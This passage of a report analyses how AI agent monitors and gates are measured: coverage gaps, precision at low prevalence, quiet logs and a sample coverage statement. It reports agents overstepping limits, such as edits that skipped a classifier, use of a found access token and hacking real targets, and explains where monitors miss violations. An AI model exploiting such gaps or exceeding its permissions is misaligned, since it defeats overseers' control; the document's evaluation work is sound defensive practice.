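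Other published claims are vaguer. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use, but the few remaining forms could still carry much of the risk. OpenAI said it covered most of its internal use of coding agents, but that claim excluded the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that a prototype monitor has reviewed a million coding-agent tasks, which could be nearly all of the company's tasks or a small fraction of them. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) says the company is still improving its monitors' coverage.

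Coverage figures also leave out timing, since an action counts as monitored even if the review happens after the agent has done the damage. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to model the controls at a generic AI company. It questions whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay is fast enough for agents, and notes that this monitoring excludes some categories of code.

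A better denominator would include only actions that could do harm. Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators check whether monitors "adequately cover consequential agent activity". A team could report coverage of only the actions that change or send something.

### Does a 1% gap compound?

McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, argues that even 99% coverage is inadequate for agents. If a monitor covers 99% of the routes by which an agent can act, and the agent takes *n* independent actions, the chance that at least one falls in the gap is

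$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If a monitor has an independent 1% chance of missing each action, the chance that it misses at least one is 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000. McCann works for Mashin, which has an interest in the paper's recommended alternative of building software so that every action has to pass through one checkpoint.

The arithmetic is right, but the 99% is the share of routes that are monitored, and the formula treats it as the chance that each action is monitored, independently of the others. Suppose there are 100 routes, one of them unmonitored, and an agent uses ten of them, chosen at random. The chance that it uses the unmonitored route is 10%, however many actions it takes. If the gap consists of whole sessions, as with the employee whose use wasn't logged, the chance that a session is unmonitored is 1%, whatever its length.

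The formula also counts every unmonitored action as a failure, although most actions are harmless. If a share *v* of actions are violations, spread evenly over the routes, the chance of at least one unmonitored violation is 1 − (1 − 0.01*v*)ⁿ. The table uses one violation per 10,000 actions:

| Event | After 100 actions | After 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| An unmonitored action, if actions are independent | 63% | 99.996% |
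| An unmonitored action, if the agent uses 10 of 100 routes | 10% | 10% |
| An unmonitored action, if the gap consists of whole sessions | 1% | 1% |
| An unmonitored violation, if actions are independent | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Repetition can help the monitor too. If an attack takes three actions, and each independently has a 1% chance of falling in the gap, all three do so only once in a million attacks. Catching one of them may be enough to stop the attack.

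But independence can also fail in a way that makes the gap worse than McCann's formula implies. A blocked agent may look for another route, and an attacker who knows about the gap will use it on the first action. In Ji and colleagues' test of auto mode, over a third of the unauthorised actions were file edits that skipped the classifier.

The argument is stronger for a company than for a single session. At the rate above, ten thousand sessions of 1,000 actions contain about 1,000 violations, of which about ten fall in the gap. If the monitor also misses 10% of the violations it receives, that adds 99 misses. Closing the gap would prevent fewer than a tenth of all misses, unless violations are concentrated in the gap.

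A single checkpoint would still be an improvement, because nobody would have to remember to monitor each new route, but it wouldn't help with the other 99 misses. McCann acknowledges that such a system would faithfully enforce a bad policy.

### Rules with a test and rules exercised

The share of rules with a test can be 100% even when the tests check the wrong thing, as the 24 passing tests for the ledger did. The share of rules exercised is stricter because it counts only rules that run during a test. It is similar to code coverage, which is the share of a program's code that its tests run.

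*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) examined whether code coverage predicts how well tests find faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew random subsets of the developers' own tests for five large Java programs, with 1,000 subsets of each size (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on) and 31,000 in total. For each subset, they measured three kinds of coverage and counted the mutants it killed.

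Never Work in Theory's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021) quotes the conclusions of a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes. Coverage had a moderate to high correlation with effectiveness when the researchers ignored the number of tests, but typically a low to moderate one among subsets of the same size, so much of the apparent value of coverage came from having more tests. Stricter kinds of coverage, which require tests to try both outcomes of a decision or every combination of its conditions, predicted effectiveness no better than counting the lines that ran. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find untested code but not as a target.

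Like the multi-agent mutation study, this one may overstate effectiveness, because it treated any mutant that the full test set failed to kill as equivalent to the original. That removed 35% of the mutants in one program.

A later paper from the same conference refined this result. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) compared test suites across many open-source projects and found that the share of statements run was the best predictor of mutants killed. The two findings are compatible. A project whose tests run 80% of its code probably has better tests than one whose tests run 20%, but among equally large suites for the same project, the one with slightly higher coverage may not be better.

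Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) propose asking how well a set of test goals represents a particular fault. Suppose a monitor has a rule against deleting backups, and the rule fails on folder names that contain a space. If the test goal is to run the rule, most tests that meet it will use a name without a space and pass despite the fault.

#### Coverage for agent workflows

In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) define coverage for workflows like those in their mutation study. The tests have to reach every agent, use every permission, make every handoff and exercise every restriction. A restriction counts as exercised only if the record contains explicit evidence, such as a blocked call or a refusal. If the agent never calls the forbidden tool, the restriction remains uncovered.

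This is a good standard for monitors too. A thousand ordinary sessions may run every rule in a gate, but if a rule has never blocked anything in a test, nobody has seen it work.

Across ten workflows, the generated tests used 54 of 75 permissions and made 36 of 48 handoffs. Tests that tried to provoke forbidden calls succeeded for 23 of 248 restrictions. The other 225 restrictions may not all have held, because some of the agents may never have attempted the forbidden call. A team should report both how many restrictions its tests exercised and how many of those held.

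The definition also gives a workflow that declares no restrictions 100% restriction coverage, because there was nothing to exercise. A pair of agent and tool that the specification doesn't mention adds nothing to the denominator, so a team could raise its coverage by deleting restrictions it hadn't tested. Kahani and Bagherzadeh warn that even full coverage doesn't guarantee safety.

A still stricter figure is the share of rules whose deletion makes at least one test fail. This is a mutation score where the only mutation is deleting a rule. But a rule can count toward this share and still be useless if it fires as often on harmless actions as on harmful ones.

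### Recall without a false-positive rate

The ledger's developer had a rule of this kind, against gaining administrator privileges. In a set of matched harmful and harmless sessions, it fired on 33 harmful sessions and 33 harmless ones. Harmful agents often ran commands as an administrator, but so did agents doing routine maintenance. A benchmark with only the harmful sessions would have shown the 33 catches but not the 33 false alarms.

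The whole monitor, with its 50.0% recall and 48.8% false-positive rate, was little better. To see what its alerts would be worth in practice, take AISI's hacking evaluation, in which, as rud.is reports, ten of 122 runs led to action against real targets on the live internet. That is a prevalence of 8.2%. If the monitor's rates held there, its precision would be

$$\frac{0.500 \times 0.082}{0.500 \times 0.082 + 0.488 \times 0.918} = 0.084$$

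The monitor would flag about 60 runs, including five of the ten harmful ones. Picking 60 runs at random would also find about five harmful ones.

When the developer stopped blocking on three rules that routine maintenance often triggered, the false-positive rate fell to 4.7%, but recall fell to 9.1%. The developer doesn't consider this an improvement. Each alert became more informative, since the monitor was now about twice as likely to fire on a harmful session as on a harmless one. But the monitor would catch only about one of AISI's ten runs, with about five false alarms.

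In general, an alert multiplies the odds that a session is harmful by recall divided by the false-positive rate. The table gives the precision of both versions at three levels of prevalence, along with that of the invented monitor from the discussion of human reviewers, which has 90% recall and a 0.4% false-positive rate:

| Share of sessions that are harmful | Original monitor | After the change | Invented monitor |
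|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2% | 8.4% | 14.7% | 95% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 69% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 2% |

Even the good monitor's precision falls from 95% to 2% when violations are rare. A monitor can therefore look ready for use on a benchmark where one session in twelve is harmful, although 98% of its alerts in production would be false.

#### A false-positive rate of zero

A low false-positive rate alone can be equally misleading. The same developer gave the monitor an accurate list of the tools each agent was allowed to use and had it look for departures from that list. The false-positive rate fell from 41.7% to zero, but the share of harmful cases the monitor missed rose from 25.9% to 100%. It missed all 54 because the agents did the damage using only permitted tools.

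The list was still useful for limiting what an agent could do, but it couldn't help the monitor recognise harm within those limits. Although the results are self-reported and other attacks might involve a forbidden tool, the weakness follows from the design.

A more detailed list might catch some of these cases. Anthropic now asks outside partners who test its models' hacking abilities to specify the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, and to give the monitor the same information. For example, an agent may be allowed to use a web browser but not to open an account on a site outside the exercise. A list of targets could catch this violation, which a list of tools would miss. Neither list would help if an agent misused a permitted tool on a permitted target.

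### When the log is quiet

A study of coding agents shows that a low alert count can be poor evidence of how well a gate works, though teams sometimes treat it as evidence of protection.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested rules files, which are instructions that coding agents read before working on a project. Three agents did tasks that could lead them to break a rule. In some tasks, the permitted address refused a request, while an older address marked "do not use" would have accepted it. Others offered a destructive administrator command or contained a planted instruction to send an access token elsewhere. A gate between the agents and a simulated service blocked requests on a fixed list of forbidden ones and logged everything it blocked.

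The gate blocked requests in 5 of 90 steps, and none of the listed requests got through. All five steps came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. The other two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, made no forbidden request in 60 steps. If the test had used only those two, the gate's log would have been empty, just as it would have been with the gate switched off.

Dhuri also ran the agents without a gate, using a file with neutral content. The same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of those 45 runs, though the service itself refused them in three of the seven. Agents seldom tried to break the rules in either condition, which is the main reason there were few alerts. The gate explains why no attempt succeeded when it was in place. The difference between 5 in 90 and 7 in 45 could be due to chance, and the two conditions differed in more than the gate. Because of a mistake in the run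 script, Dhuri never ran the rules file without a gate on these tasks, so the study can't show whether the file itself prevented anything.

Counting alerts can also exaggerate the number of steps with an attempt. The five steps produced 11 blocked requests, seven of them from one run in which the agent kept trying.

More worryingly, the log contained nothing about behaviour that wasn't on the gate's list. In 15 runs with the destructive command and no rules file, the gate blocked nothing. In five of them, OpenCode used a powerful access token it had found in a file the task didn't need. The gate checked where a request was going, not whether the agent had been given the token it used. Dhuri notes that the gate works only for boundaries that somebody can write down in advance.

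A log can also be empty because nothing is writing to it. According to The Next Web, this was the case for eleven months of the traffic under Anthropic's internal flag. To interpret a low alert count, a team needs to know how often agents attempt violations and what share of those attempts the monitor catches. It can estimate the share caught by planting violations, but measuring how often agents attempt them requires an independent record of what the agents did, like the request log that Dhuri's simulated service kept.

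### A model coverage statement

A team can avoid most of these problems by publishing a short statement instead of a single percentage. This one is for an invented gate that checks shell commands:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dates and versions | Tests ran from 1 to 5 December 2026 on prompt 14, the classifier model of 20 November and agent version 3.2. The results lapse if any of these changes. |
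| Denominator | Agents ran 2,400,000 shell commands in November, according to the system that launches them. |
| Commands that reached the gate | 2,280,000 (95%). The rest came from evaluations (90,000) and from subagents with checks switched off (30,000). |
| Planted violations blocked | Deletions: 57 of 60. Use of found credentials: 41 of 50. Data leaks: 38 of 40. |
| Benign twins blocked | Deletions: 3 of 60. Use of credentials: 10 of 50. Data transfers: 1 of 40. |
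| Blocks in real use | 9,000 in November. Reviewers read a random 300 and judged 12 to be violations. |
| Rules | The gate has 22. Deleting the rule makes a test fail for 17 of them. |
| If the classifier is down | The gate blocks the command. The team last tested this on 3 December. |
| Source of the test cases | A separate team wrote them, and the developers never used them for tuning. |
| Known gaps | File edits inside the project skip the gate. The team has no tests for log tampering or for attacks spread over several sessions. |

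The team could have reported "95% coverage and 91% recall" from the same data. Both figures would be correct, but the 91% averages three types of violation, and the gate is much weaker on found credentials, where it blocks 82% of violations and 20% of their harmless counterparts.

The statement needs false-alarm rates for both the benign twins and real use. The gate blocked 9% of the benign twins, which the team made difficult on purpose. This rate indicates how well the gate separates violations from similar harmless actions. In real use, 4% of the sampled blocks were violations, so about 8,600 of the 9,000 blocks were false alarms, or 0.4% of the commands that reached the gate. That rate indicates how much the gate will annoy users.

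Readers can also combine the rows to estimate what share of violations the gate stops. If violations involving found credentials are spread evenly over all commands, and real ones are as easy to catch as planted ones, the gate stops about 78% of them (0.95 × 0.82). If half of them occur in the evaluations and subagents that bypass the gate, it stops 41%. The team may not know which estimate is closer to the truth, but readers who can see where the missing 5% came from will know to ask.
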